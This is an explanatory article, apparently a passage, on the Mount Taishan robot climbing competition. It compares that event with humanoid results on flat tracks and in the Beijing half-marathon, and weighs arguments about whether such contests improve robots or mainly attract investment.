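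The claim to be the first competition is much more plausible. The DARPA underground competition had already tested legged robots on rough ground, but not on a mountain, and the Beijing races took place on prepared surfaces. Still, it is hard to prove that nobody has held a smaller contest on a hillside, and 滕 and 张 don't explain how anyone checked. More earlier events could also count as the first if "mountain" meant any steep natural ground, or "embodied intelligence" any robot that senses and moves.

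Organisers of robot events often claim a world first. CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025) used the same description for a race in Beijing. Anyone who invents a new format can call it a world first, so the label is weak evidence of technical progress. "First known robot competition on a mountain path" would be a safer description of the Mount Taishan event.

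### Robots on flat tracks

The Beijing events show how much terrain affects robots' times. CPTV's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half marathon world record* reports that a humanoid from the phone maker Honor won the 2026 half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. At the World Humanoid Robot Games that August, Tien Kung Ultra ran a 100 m heat in 9.39 seconds, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). 张, 滕 and 邵 give its best time as 8.64 seconds. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

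| Event | Ground | Distance | Best humanoid time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, August 2026 | Indoor track | 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |
| Beijing half-marathon, 2026 | Road | 21.1 km | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| Mount Taishan, official segment | Paving and 600 steps | 1.6 km | 27:26 | 1.0 m/s |
| Mount Taishan, challenge segment | Paving and 1,500 steps | 1.7 km | 55:34 | 0.5 m/s |

Humanoids have passed the best human runners on flat ground, but the best one in this race climbed the old stone steps about as fast as a tourist. The robot that won the half-marathon ran about seven times as fast as the NE01 climbed its easier segment. They are different robots, and a machine built for a road race has long, light legs and software tuned for one kind of movement. People also slow down on stairs, but by much less. Sang Kehao averaged 2.2 m/s up most of the mountain, more than a third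 of the speed of a world-class half-marathon runner on the road.

The August games were also much larger, with 666 teams and 2,056 robots from 16 countries in an Olympic speed-skating hall. Most track races there required full autonomy, which is easier to demand on a marked indoor track, where a stray robot hits a barrier rather than a rock wall or a shop.

The 2025 half-marathon was more lenient than the Mount Taishan competition in at least one respect. Teams could replace the whole robot, not just its battery, for a time penalty. With that rule on Mount Taishan, Yongda Zhicheng could have sent out a second G1 when the first overheated. The rule suits an event meant to have many finishers, but when a team uses several robots, its finishing time does not show how long any one of them lasts.

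### The argument over robot contests

One of supporters' two arguments for these events is that they attract attention. Xiang Ligang, president of the Beijing Institute of Intelligent Era Industry, compared robot sports with early exhibitions of aircraft and cars, and told Zhang that such events show how mature a technology is and attract investment. Videos of stumbling robots and breathless engineers spread widely on Chinese social media, where 张, 滕 and 邵 found mostly encouragement. This argument is probably correct, but an entertaining video can attract investment as easily as a reliable machine can.

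The other argument is that contests improve the robots. Xiang said that weaknesses show up quickly when many robots face the same conditions, and that teams can learn from their rivals' methods. Zhou Tong of Yobotics said that 3 m/s may seem fast enough in the laboratory, but a team that wants to win a race will try for 6 or 7 m/s, which forces it to improve the robot's algorithms, hardware and structure.

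The Mount Taishan competition provides some evidence for this. On the path, Zhang Guoteng's team at Shandong University found faults that it had not seen in the laboratory, and his student Li Zhongzheng said the race run was the team's best result in days of trying. The fastest reported quadruped time also fell from about an hour in qualifying to under 44 minutes in the race. A different robot and better weather could account for much of that drop, so it does not show how much any one team improved.

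Learning from rivals is harder than Xiang suggests. A team can see that another robot crouches or wears shoes, but it can't see the robot's software or motor temperatures. If the organisers published records of falls, stops and failures, every company could learn from all 89 teams.

A contest on a known course also rewards preparation for that course, such as the weeks of practice and mapping before this contest. This preparation was sensible, and the operators of a delivery robot that works on one mountain can do the same. But a rescue robot has to climb stairs that nobody has mapped for it. An extra stage on a path the teams had never seen would test that ability directly.

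Sceptics mostly accept that the robots can climb but doubt that climbing is the hard part of a job. China Daily's *Robots' mountain climbing shows industry advances* (2026) combines interviews with Zhang Guoteng and Wang Xiao, the industrial internet engineer, without marking who said what. One of them, probably Wang, said the robots' mobility had met basic requirements but that this did not make them ready for real work. 煦烽科技C位 notes that an inspection robot also has to recognise a fault when it reaches the equipment. A factory robot has to grip and fit parts precisely.

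The same expert listed four requirements for robots in dangerous workplaces such as mines and chemical plants. First, the robot's body must be sealed against dust and unable to set off an explosion. Second, the robot must perform its task accurately and with enough force. Third, it must deal with abnormal conditions by itself. Fourth, when a situation goes beyond its safe limits, it must shut down, call for help or let a person take control from a distance. The race barely tested the first two requirements and tested the third only in part. For the fourth, many teams relied on a person running a few metres behind the robot.
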